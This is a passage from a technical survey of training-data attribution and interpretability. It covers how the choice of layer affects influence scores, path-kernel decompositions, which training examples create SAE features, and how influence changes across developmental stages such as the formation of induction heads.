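| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The first layer stores an embedding vector for each word in the vocabulary. Yeh and colleagues found that its scores detect more than shared words, because the gradient passes back through every higher layer before it reaches the embeddings. They compared the gradients for the word "not" in pairs of sentences. The similarity was 0.34 when both sentences used it as a plain negation and had the same label, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only".

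Yeh and colleagues got larger gaps with BERT, a transformer that they fine-tuned to classify text. On a set of toxic and harmless comments, with 50,000 for training, removing supporters changed the prediction by −0.013 when last-layer TracIn chose them and by −0.100 when the embedding version did. Removing opponents changed it by 0.023 and 0.149, respectively. Part of the advantage comes from shared words, since a baseline combining word overlap with the gradient at the model's output reached −0.067. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, that baseline reached only −0.004, while a shortened version of the embedding score reached −0.198. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to classifiers trained as a whole, and say that it may not hold for models that generate text.

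Vitel and Chhabra (2025) replied in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They corrupted the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned four models, scored every training example separately in each group of layers, removed the 30% with the worst scores and retrained. They repeated each configuration with 10 random seeds. If cancellation were the problem, filtering with layers that had lower cancellation ratios should have given better accuracy. The rank correlations between ratio and accuracy ranged from −0.4 to 0.3, and many were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Vitel and Chhabra computed the ratio at one checkpoint, while Yeh and colleagues summed it over training, so they tested a rougher version of the measure.

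Vitel and Chhabra also proved that adding a weight with extreme cancellation can make scores better at separating a corrupted example from a clean one. Suppose the corrupted example pushes a weight by −5 and the clean one pushes it by +5. The pushes cancel, so the ratio is infinite. But a validation example that pushes the weight by +1 gives the two examples scores of −5 and +5, which separates them perfectly. The theorem only guarantees that such a validation example exists, so it refutes the general rule but doesn't show that high cancellation usually helps.

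Their results by layer varied between models:

- On Mistral 7B, the best scores came from layers 8–15 and 0–7 of 32, using DataInf, an approximation that includes curvature. These had win rates of 0.71 and 0.69 in paired comparisons with other configurations. The best layers beat the worst by 10–15% in accuracy.
- On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, layers 7–13 were the most consistent.
- On RoBERTa-Large, the last quarter of the attention layers did best with DataInf, while TracIn did best on the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues would expect.
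- On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

Both groups found that the final classification layer did badly with ordinary scores, but Vitel and Chhabra's result depended on how they combined the scores. Averaging lets a few huge values dominate, so they also tried a voting rule. For each validation example, the training example with the lowest influence gets the most votes, the next lowest gets fewer, and so on. Under this rule, TracIn on Mistral's classification layer rose from 12th place to joint first, so the layer evidently contained usable information that averaging had hidden.

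The two tests also measure different things, since Yeh and colleagues looked for the examples behind one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that harm a model across a whole validation set. Embeddings could well be better for the first task and middle layers for the second. No single layer seems able to stand in for the rest. Vitel and Chhabra found that scores agreed within the early, middle and late groups of layers but correlated only weakly between groups, which fits the earlier warning from Grosse and colleagues that scoring a subset of layers misses influential sequences.

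More recent work on generative models also favours the middle layers. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) tested every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B, using each layer's gradients to select the same amount of fine-tuning data and measuring the results on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Data selected with middle-layer gradients gave the best performance, and the paper's own measure of a layer's suitability peaked around layer 15 of 32. The paper recommends a region of middle layers instead of a fixed layer number.

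However, choosing better layers may not be enough to make influence functions work well. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. Vitel and Chhabra point out that those experiments averaged over all layers and expect a better choice of layers to help, but their own Llama results give reason to doubt this.

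### Splitting a prediction by example, weight and step

The layer profiles above describe a finished model, whereas *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a prediction by training example, weight and training step at the same time. The method starts from the fact that a model's final prediction equals its prediction before training plus the changes made at every step. Each change comes from an update to the weights, and each update comes from the gradients of particular examples.

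To make the sum exact, the method has to handle curvature within a step. Suppose that a prediction is $\theta^2$ and one step moves $\theta$ from 1 to 0.8. The prediction changes by −0.36. Multiplying the gradient at the start, 2, by the movement gives −0.4, which is the kind of error TracIn makes. The average gradient between the two points is 1.8, and $1.8\times(-0.2)=-0.36$ exactly. If one example had pushed the weight by −0.3 and another by +0.1, their shares would be −0.54 and +0.18. In general,

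$$f_{\text{final}}(x)=f_{\text{initial}}(x)-\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\bar g_{s,i}(x)\Big(\sum_k u_{s,i}(z_k)+r_{s,i}\Big),$$

where $s$ runs over steps, $i$ over weights and $k$ over training examples. The factor $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the prediction during the step, $u$ is the part of the update due to one example, and $r$ is the part due to weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Summing the products $\bar g\,u$ over the training path gives a measure of similarity between two examples, called a path kernel. Eichin and colleagues extended an existing kernel of this kind to AdamW, a common training algorithm that averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight. An example can therefore keep contributing for several steps after its batch.

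Adding up the shares of one layer's weights gives a layer profile, and keeping the training steps separate shows how the profile changed during training. The full table of shares would be enormous. One can save computation by using only some of the training steps, or by adding up the training gradients over the examples before multiplying, which loses the shares of single examples.

To check the method, Eichin and colleagues approximated each average gradient with 10 or 100 points along the step and compared the reconstructed predictions with the real ones. With 10 points, the reconstruction matched 99.7% and 99.8% of the decisions of two image classifiers, but only 74.8% of those of a small transformer trained on arithmetic. With 100 points, it matched all of them. Since the formula is an identity, this confirms the numerical accuracy but doesn't test whether an example's share predicts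 what would happen without that example.

ExPLAIND is better supported as an account of which weights matter than of which training examples do. In a more demanding test of the weights' shares, Eichin and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked weights of an image classifier, left its output layer intact, and set the rest to zero. With 70–99% of the weights removed, accuracy was comparable to that of a standard pruning method that retrains the network as it goes, and the outputs stayed closer to the original model's. In tests of whether the shares of training examples predicted the effect of changing the data, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, but none of the methods did well.

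The arithmetic transformer, which adds two numbers modulo 113, is a standard case of grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising. It reached nearly perfect training accuracy around step 800 but perfect test accuracy only at step 1,939. During memorisation, the output layer (the decoder) had the most influence. The influence of the attention and first MLP weights peaked next, followed by a second peak in the decoder. The embeddings became important late, and their influence kept rising slightly while that of the other layers declined, as weight decay came to dominate. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers first learned a general way to represent the numbers, and that the embeddings and decoder then aligned with it.

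They tested this by transplanting layers. A network with random weights, except for attention and first-MLP weights copied from the finished model, generalised within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. The attention weights alone were enough. Putting the finished embeddings and decoder into a half-trained model improved its predictions, while other combinations made them worse. This is good causal evidence for the layers' roles in this one model, but it doesn't test the examples' shares of influence, although these had a sensible pattern. In the decoder, the influence of training sums on test sums was cyclical, with a period of about two at first and much longer periods later. By the end, the similarity between predictions roughly followed a single cycle through all 113 answers.

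Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using 37 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they simulated a single update on a new batch with the same mix of languages as the original training. Most of the improvement came from MLP weights until about step 60,000, and then the shares from attention weights and from intermediate and lower layers grew. The method reconstructed the loss changes very accurately, but only for 37 simulated updates in a run with many thousands. If the pattern is real, a profile computed from the final weights, like those of Grosse and colleagues, could differ a good deal from one computed halfway through training.

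### What a layer profile leaves out

Each layer's term in the sum can be computed separately only because the approximation ignores interactions between layers. Suppose layers 1 and 2 in the three-layer example do interact, so that the two curvature entries linking them are 1. Their estimated weight shifts become +3 and −2 instead of +2 and −1, and their contributions become +6 and −6. With layer 3 unchanged, the total goes from +0.5 to −0.5, so a training example that looked helpful now looks harmful. ExPLAIND avoids this problem by splitting the updates that training actually made, but its shares don't account for how removing an example would change later updates.

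Because Grosse and colleagues left out the attention weights, a training sequence could also help to build an induction head without the effect appearing in their profiles. Other results suggest that the omission matters. Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned their models through small added matrices, and they detected the largest number of corrupted examples using the matrices attached to the attention heads' value weights, which determine what information a head passes on. Attention weights also became more important later in EuroLLM's training. Nobody has measured how much including them would change the profile of the 52-billion-weight model.

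Even a complete profile would show where an example changed the weights, which may not be where the model does the relevant computation. In a network that outputs $\theta_2\theta_1x$, the gradient for $\theta_1$ is proportional to $\theta_2$, so layer 1's share depends on layer 2. In a more realistic case, the embedding scores for "not" distinguished negation from "not only". The embedding of "not" is the same vector in both sentences, so the distinction must come from higher layers. Li and colleagues raise the related problem that changes in weights need not correspond to changes in behaviour.

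Simple facts may be another such case. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on them was concentrated in the upper layers, while experiments that intervened on a model's activations had located factual knowledge in the middle layers. Both findings could be correct if the middle layers retrieve a fact and further training on it mostly adjusts how the upper layers turn it into words. A layer profile alone can't show whether this explanation is right or one of the two methods is wrong.

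## Readings of trained models: examples that activate a feature and examples that created it

Researchers usually explain an SAE feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. *DECODE* (2026), a paper on automating this, describes one feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics, and another that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests typos. The texts that activate a feature may not be the ones that led the model to learn it, because they come from whatever corpus someone searched and may not have been in the training data at all.

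People often run together three questions about features:

- Which inputs activate a feature most? To answer this, one keeps the weights fixed and varies the input.
- Which training examples caused the feature to form? This requires changing the training data, or estimating what would happen if one did.
- Which features affect the output? Here one keeps the input and the weights fixed and changes the feature's activation directly, for example by setting it to zero.

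A feature's list of top-activating texts depends only on the finished weights, the SAE and the texts searched. If two training runs reached the same weights from different data, the lists would be identical even though the feature had different causes in each run.

### Why a strong activator may teach little

A single logistic unit predicts 1 with probability $p=\sigma(wx+b)$, where $x$ is the size of the input and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For an example whose correct answer is 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ has size $(1-p)x$. A large input therefore changes $w$ a lot only while $p$ is still well below 1. The table shows two such examples at the start of training, when $w=b=0$, and later, when $w=1.5$ and other examples have lowered $b$ to −2.9.

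| Input size | Prediction at the start | Gradient at the start | Later prediction | Later gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At the later point, the input of size 5 activates the unit far more strongly than the other input, but its gradient is only a sixteenth as large. At the start, its gradient was five times as large as the other's. So an input that strongly activates a feature may still have mattered to the feature's history, and a ranking of inputs by gradient can reverse between checkpoints.

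Counterexamples can also shape a feature without activating it once it is trained. Suppose a unit learns to detect French from two inputs, one for accented letters and one for the letter ñ, with weights 2 and 0 and $b=-1$. At first, it gives accented French and Spanish texts the same probability of being French, 0.73. A Spanish text containing ñ has a gradient of 0.73 on the second weight, so training on it lowers that weight. French texts without ñ have zero gradient on it. Once the weight has fallen to −6, with the others unchanged, the Spanish text gets a probability of 0.007. The text would not appear near the top of a list of activating texts, but without texts like it in training, the unit would still respond to Spanish.

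If the unit had a hard cutoff, a text that left it at zero would send no gradient through it, so a counterexample would have to activate the unit early in training or act through other parts of the network. But an SAE's cutoff isn't part of the language model, so a text that falls below it can still change the model weights that write along the feature's direction.

### What a list of top activators depends on

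The examples that most activate a feature also change with the corpus. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron, or a direction combining several neurons, could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. This happened partly because common corpora cover only narrow slices of possible English. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets.

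*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studied neurons that promote a particular next token, argues that its results may avoid the illusion because each set of top-activating prompts came from at least two parts of a diverse corpus. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

Lists of top activators for SAE features also depend on the data searched. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran 10 million tokens, in passages of 256, through a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never activated. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% activated fewer than 200 times, and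 the paper suggests that the larger SAE had learned more dataset-specific features. The top activators listed for a rare feature may therefore depend heavily on the sample and even on the passage length.

In the standard check on a feature's label, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), one language model writes a description from the texts that activate the feature, and another uses the description to predict activations on new text. Some researchers also test whether the description can be used to generate new inputs that activate the feature. A label could pass both tests and still give no information about which training examples were needed for the feature to form.

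An SAE also has its own training data, which complicates the question of what created a feature. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that SAEs trained on data unlike the model's own can learn artefacts of that data instead of patterns in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same data and the same layer of Llama 3 8B but from different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. So a feature may exist because of the model's training data, the SAE's training data or the SAE's random seed.

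Even within one input, a feature may be most active in one place because of something elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied an image model that divides each picture into patches. One feature, which they labelled "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but their attribution method traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. To test the method, they added patches to a blank image in order of attribution. This restored the feature's activation much better than adding the most active patches first.

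Han and colleagues inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. The most active patches rarely differed from the patches driving the activation in early layers, but they did for about 14% of features in layer 22. Attention also moves information between positions in language models, so the token where a text feature is most active may not be the one driving the activation. Han and colleagues left that question for future work.

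### Active features and influential features

A highly active feature may have little effect on the output. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GradSAE, which estimates a feature's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A feature with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 therefore scores higher (0.5) than one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 (0.1). They applied GradSAE to Gemma 2 9B Instruct on questions about short passages and ranked features separately by activation and by estimated effect. The top sets contained about 51 features each, half the average number active at once, and only 18% of the features in one set were also in the other.

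Shu and colleagues don't give a chance baseline, so this figure is hard to interpret. If both rankings had drawn on the same 103 or so features, two random halves of that set would have overlapped by about 50%, so 18% would be less than chance. But both rankings average over all the tokens in the prompt, and different tokens activate different features, so the pool of features was probably much larger and the chance overlap much lower.

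The masking experiment is better evidence. It used only questions that the model answered correctly and set the 10 highest-ranked features to zero. Exact-match accuracy fell to 92% when features were ranked by activation and to 51% when they were ranked by GradSAE. GradSAE had an advantage because it chose features by their estimated effect on the same answer that the test measured, but that effect is what the activation ranking leaves out. Across different questions about the same passage, the top features by activation overlapped by 90%, while those chosen by GradSAE overlapped by 50%. This suggests that activation mostly reflected the passage and that estimated effect depended much more on the question.

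Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why observing activations isn't enough to tell how changing them would affect the output. If two activations are always equal in the observations and the output copies the second, a regression of the output on the first has a slope of 1. It therefore predicts that raising the first by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output doesn't change, because it depends only on the second. More generally, they prove that observed activations and outputs don't determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a direction absent from the observations. The gradient provides the missing information.

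They tested this on four language models with one SAE each, using tasks such as recalling capitals, copying patterns and simple arithmetic. When setting a feature to zero changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A probe, in the form of a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation, was right in only 17–35%.

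Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe read activations only at the last token, so a rate this far below 50% doesn't mean that reversing the probe's predictions would work well. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features selected by one discovery method had a measurable estimated effect, but the probe assigned them almost none, nearly always because they never activated at the last token. Averaging over positions fixed most of this problem, but the probes still overstated the effects. The gradient was also inaccurate when Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their maximum observed activation, and the real effect usually differed from its prediction by more than half of the predicted size.

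Both studies concern effects on the output. Many ordinary training texts could have created a feature with a large effect, and neither method would identify those texts.

### Tracing a representation through weight updates

Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, a paper first posted in 2021, proposed a more direct link from internal representations to training examples. A layer's final weight matrix $W$ is its starting matrix $W_0$ plus every update made during training. If $h$ is the layer's input for some image, the representation it computes, before the nonlinearity, therefore splits into

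$$Wh=W_0h+\sum_t\Delta_t h,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the update at step $t$. Pfahler and Morik leave out the $W_0$ term. They score each step by the dot product of $\Delta_t h$ with the whole representation $Wh$, then add up the scores of all the steps that used a given example.

For instance, suppose that $W_0$ is zero and two updates contribute (2, 1) and (1, 3), which sum to a representation of (3, 4). Their scores are 10 and 15, so the second update ranks higher. One could instead trace a single feature by taking the dot product of each contribution with the feature's direction. For a feature along the first coordinate, these products are 2 and 1, so the first update ranks higher. The examples most responsible for a whole representation may therefore differ from those most responsible for a feature within it.

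Training normally uses many examples per update, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Pfahler and Morik therefore trained an image classifier on batches from a single class, so that each update could at least be credited to a class. They added a few images from all classes, used only to keep the network's internal normalisation stable. For a picture of a truck, the most influential images in an early layer were trucks photographed from a similar angle. Pictures of cars were influential in between, and in a later layer the most influential images were trucks from many angles. In one late layer, the influential images were a confusing mixture of classes, which Pfahler and Morik traced to very large updates at the start of training.

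They also note that the more interesting influences on a classifier may be examples of other classes that it misclassified during training, like the Spanish texts above. A search for top activators would miss these.

The split is exact once $W_0$ is included, but it doesn't estimate what would happen if an example were left out of training. It holds $h$ at its final value, so it leaves out the effect of updates in earlier layers on $h$. Like TracIn, it also leaves out how each update changed later ones. Pfahler and Morik didn't retrain models to test the scores, and their method didn't cover transformers. Saving 11,685 updates to a 129-megabyte model took 1.5 terabytes. At four bytes per weight, saving 100,000 updates to a model with a billion weights would take about 400 terabytes.

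### Comparing the two lists

None of the studies discussed here directly compares a feature's top-activating texts with its most influential training texts. Chen and colleagues come closest by listing high-influence texts for two SAE features of Pythia-70M. For one feature the texts are full of LaTeX mathematics, and for the other they have many line breaks. These look like texts that would activate the features, but Chen and colleagues present them as preliminary examples, without activation lists or retraining.

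Their setup for SAE features also computes influence through the feature's encoder and decoder weights, which belong to the SAE and were not used in training the language model. The scores may therefore be better evidence of which texts would change the SAE feature than of which texts formed the corresponding structure in the model.

A proper test would first draw both lists from the same stretch of training data and compare their overlap with chance. Two random lists of 1,000 texts from a pool of a million would share one text on average. The lists should come from several checkpoints, because the ranking by influence can reverse between them. Even a large overlap wouldn't show which texts mattered, so the next step would be to retrain the model without the texts that appear only on the activation list, and separately without an equal number that appear only on the influence list. Controls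 would remove random texts and texts matched for source and repetition. Chen and colleagues used similar controls when they tested attention heads by adding data.

Recognising the feature after retraining is difficult, because Paulo and Belrose's result implies that a feature can disappear from an SAE even when the model has not changed. One solution is to choose a set of labelled texts in advance, including near misses such as Spanish texts for a French feature, and measure how well the best-matching feature in each retrained model separates them by label. Repeating the procedure with the same data and new seeds would show how much this score varies by chance. If removing the texts found only by activation weakened or delayed the feature as much as removing those found only by influence, researchers could use activation as a guide to training causes, which would take much less compute.

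## Readings along training: influence that changes as the model learns

The logistic unit in the previous section had a larger gradient on the large input at the start of training and on the small input later. If whole networks behave the same way, an influence score computed from the final weights misses most of how an example's influence changed during training. To find out which data produced a component, we would need to know when the component formed and how strongly each kind of data could affect the model at that time.

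### Finding stages in the LLC curve

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for developmental stages in a small language model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about 3 million weights. They trained it on natural text for 50,000 steps and estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout the run, because the boundaries between stages are hard to see in the loss alone.

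They fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC and the loss both change more slowly as training goes on. A boundary is a point where the slope reaches zero, or comes within a small tolerance of zero before growing again. The reasoning is that, as data accumulate, a Bayesian posterior can stay on one solution for a while and then shift quickly to another, so a plateau in the LLC would be a pause between two such shifts.

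This procedure gave five stages, and Hoogland and colleagues then checked what the model learned in each.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (which token tends to follow the current one) |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
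| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing distinctive found |

The induction circuit began to form earlier than the table suggests. During LM2, the heads that later made up the circuit were starting to write to and read from the same directions in the activations. Data that helped prepare the circuit may therefore have influenced the model thousands of steps before a prefix-matching score would show any effect.

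The LLC fell slightly in LM3 while the loss kept falling, so by this measure the model became simpler as it improved. Hoogland and colleagues found a much larger drop in a second transformer, which learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In one stage, its LLC fell by 44.1 while its loss fell by only 0.05. Over that stage and the one before it, many weights in its last normalisation layer shrank to zero, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, two common measures of curvature, showed only one of this model's four stage boundaries.

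The first four language stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, although LM5 split further in three of them. The stage boundaries still depend on the checkpoint frequency, the amount of smoothing applied to the curve and the chosen tolerance. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a model in training usually isn't at one. The LLC estimates were stable when the localisation was strong enough, but explaining why is an open problem. Computing them took about 200 GPU hours for a model of only 3 million weights.

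Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence for a link between the LLC and development suggestive, because they haven't shown that changes in one cause changes in the other. A stage boundary also doesn't identify the data that drove the change. Identifying that data requires measuring influence at each checkpoint.

### Why influence should peak at a transition

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the BIF for this purpose and derives how it should change when the posterior shifts from one solution to another. Suppose the posterior assigns probability $1-p$ to an old phase and $p$ to a new one. Two examples have average losses $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the old phase and $m_1-g_1$ and $m_2-g_2$ in the new one, so $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the improvements in average loss. Let $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ be the covariances of the two losses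 within each phase.

The average product of the two losses within a phase is their covariance plus the product of their averages. Over the whole posterior, it is therefore

$$(1-p)(C_{\text{old}}+m_1m_2)+p\big(C_{\text{new}}+(m_1-g_1)(m_2-g_2)\big).$$

Subtracting the product of the overall averages, $(m_1-pg_1)(m_2-pg_2)$, leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_1,\ell_2)=(1-p)\,C_{\text{old}}+p\,C_{\text{new}}+p(1-p)\,g_1g_2.$$

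The first two terms together give the average influence within phases, and the last is nonzero only while the posterior is split between phases. Suppose both within-phase covariances are −0.1 and the loss gaps are 2 and 1. As before, a negative BIF means the examples help each other.

| Probability of the new phase | Between-phase term | Covariance | BIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
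| 0.05 | 0.095 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | +0.22 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The two examples are slightly harmful to each other far from the transition, but quite helpful at an even split between the phases, because extra weight on either one shifts the balance towards the new phase, where both have lower losses. If the new phase improved one example and worsened the other, the between-phase term would be negative and the two would be most harmful to each other at the transition. The term is largest for examples whose losses differ most between the phases, so a peak in influence could identify the data that characterise a transition.

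The peak can be narrow. In the earlier free-energy example, a loss difference of 0.0018 made the two solutions equally probable at 10,000 training examples. If that difference stays fixed, the more complex solution's probability, calculated from the leading terms of the free energy, rises from 5% to 95% as the number of examples grows from about 8,200 to 11,800.

The derivation is hard to apply to measured scores because it requires a posterior that covers both phases, whereas researchers normally choose the localisation strength to keep the sampler out of neighbouring minima. A peak in the local BIF might therefore have another cause.

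### A network that learns about animals before dogs

Lee and colleagues first tested their predictions on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. The network learns which of 15 properties belong to each of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The data form a hierarchy, with animals and plants at the top, then mammals and birds among the animals, then individual species.

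When such a network starts from small weights, it learns each level of the hierarchy along an S-shaped curve. If a distinction accounts for a share $s$ of the correlation between inputs and outputs (a singular value, in the mathematics), the network's grasp of it at time $t$ is

$$g(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/g(0)},$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. With $g(0)=0.001$, the network has half learned a distinction of strength 2 by $t=1.9\tau$ and one of strength 1 by $t=3.5\tau$. Broad distinctions are stronger, so the network separates animals from plants before mammals from birds, and mammals from birds before dogs from cats.

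The dog's influence on the sparrow changed sign during training. Extra weight on the dog improved the network's predictions for the sparrow while the network was learning what animals have in common, but worsened them while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. To see how extra weight can do harm, suppose the network still makes a single prediction for both animals on the property "has fur", which is 1 for the dog and 0 for the sparrow. The best compromise is 0.5. Doubling the dog's weight moves the prediction to 0.67 and raises the squared error on the sparrow from 0.25 to 0.44. Once the network can separate mammals from birds, it can predict a different value for each animal.

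Lee and colleagues compared the BIF with an analytic solution and with leave-one-out retraining, in which they removed the dog and tracked the loss on every other item throughout training. All three methods gave curves with similar sign changes and peaks, and the peaks came when the network's internal representations of two groups separated. However, the BIF results they showed used the sampling settings that correlated best with retraining, which overstates the agreement. The analytic curve needs no sampling, so it is better evidence that the pattern is real.

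They also tested the timing directly by removing the dog for just 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in training. The loss on the cat rose most when the dog was missing around pass 3,000, when the dog was most helpful to the cat according to the BIF. Removing the dog lowered the cat's loss most around pass 6,000, when the dog was most harmful according to the BIF. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected from its more distant place in the hierarchy. The experiment added up the change in loss only while the dog was missing, so it doesn't show whether a short gap does lasting damage.

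These experiments give stronger support to the claim that influence peaks and changes sign than to the two-phase explanation. Damped classical influence functions showed the same pattern without a between-phase term, and the fur example can also be explained without one. The BIF also tended to match retraining best under strong localisation, which keeps the sampler close to a single solution.

### Induction and brackets in Pythia

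Lee and colleagues sorted tokens into classes by their role in the text, then averaged the normalised BIF between classes at successive checkpoints of the language model Pythia-14M. One class consists of induction tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same text. Left and right delimiters, such as opening and closing brackets, form two more. The researchers excluded pairs of identical tokens from the averages because these could be highly correlated for trivial reasons.

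Influence among induction tokens began to strengthen around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Lee and colleagues note that Tigges and colleagues found a similar course for the induction circuit itself in Pythia models in 2024. The influence at step 128 may partly reflect bigrams. Any repeated pair counts as induction, including common ones such as "of the", which a model can predict from bigram statistics alone, and the model studied by Hoogland and colleagues learned bigrams well before it formed induction heads.

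A second experiment avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, because the public checkpoints were too far apart. They measured influence on sequences whose first half was random tokens and whose second half repeated them. No two sequences shared a token, so the second halves had little in common except that induction could predict them. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, just after the heads' induction scores began to rise. Influence involving the first halves stayed low. This is good evidence that the BIF detects when two texts start to depend on the same mechanism.

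Left and right delimiters had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, then an increasingly harmful one as the model learned to distinguish them. This resembles the dog and sparrow example, if the model first learns what brackets have in common and then where each kind belongs. The averages for left and right delimiters hide differences between bracket shapes. The influence between matching opening and closing brackets could become helpful as training went on for curly, square and angle brackets, but it did not for parentheses.

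Normalising these scores preserves changes of sign but can shrink or move a peak, so their peaks don't correspond exactly to those in the derivation. If each loss in the earlier numerical example also has a variance of 1 within each phase, then at an even split the variances rise to 2 and 1.25, and the covariance of 0.4 becomes a correlation of only 0.25.

### Adding weight to data at a chosen time

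If influence measures how receptive a model is to certain data, extra weight on that data should have different effects at different times. Lee and colleagues tested this on a 3-million-parameter transformer trained for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 during a single 500-step window. A control run had no extra weighting, and all runs had the same initial parameters and data order. They tracked the highest induction score of any head in the second layer.

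| Window of extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed, or no stable heads |
| 2,000–2,500 | Similar timing to the run without extra weight |
| 3,000–3,500 | Faster formation |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Faster formation, with a sharp rise during the window |

The heads formed at around step 7,000 without extra weight and as early as step 5,000 with it. Extra induction data worked better when the circuit was beginning to form than earlier, when it could prevent stable heads from forming at all. In the run without extra weight, the BIF between induction tokens fell gradually for the first 2,000 steps and faster after that. The intervention helped in windows that coincided with this faster fall.

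The experiment shows that timing matters in this model, since nothing else differed between the runs. It provides weaker evidence that the BIF is a useful predictor. The BIF mostly declined over the six windows, so any quantity that changed steadily with training, even the step number, would have put them in much the same order. The experiment also lacked a run with extra weight on an equal number of other tokens. Extra weight on any tokens may have caused some of the early harm by distorting the loss while the model was still learning basic statistics.

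### Totals that cancel

Methods that add up an example's effects over training, such as TracIn, can understate the influence of examples whose effects change sign. Suppose one example lowers the loss on a test item by 0.6 in an early stage and raises it by 0.5 in a later one. Its total is a reduction of 0.1, so it ranks below an example whose only effect was to lower the loss by 0.2, even though its effect in each stage was larger.

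Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may still accurately measure an example's cumulative effect, but they object that it can hide which stage the example affected. Distinguishing the stages doesn't necessarily require the BIF, because one can also look at TracIn's terms or ExPLAIND's shares separately for each period of training. However, neither a single TracIn term nor the BIF at a checkpoint gives an example's effect on the finished model.

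*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses unrolling to estimate how the final loss would change if one example were missing from one step and all later batches stayed the same. The same text can therefore have different scores at different steps. An early text on quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow, since the model can learn the same things from them. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of score assumes that removing an example doesn't change which data come later.

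Wang and colleagues measured influence throughout the training of Pythia-410M on 1% of its usual corpus. Average influence was high very early, stayed low for a long period, and rose gradually towards the end. Selecting better batches only in the early and late periods, which made up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as selecting them throughout. Selecting them only in the early period, under 4% of training, gave about half the improvement. These scores measure influence on the final loss on general text, so low scores in the middle don't mean that nothing important formed then. An example could be essential to when a circuit forms and still score close to zero if later examples would have produced the same circuit anyway.

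Important examples also need not be concentrated in a critical period. Chen and colleagues found that the samples most influential for induction heads were spread evenly over training. This can happen if suitable data arrive throughout training and the model responds to them differently as it develops.

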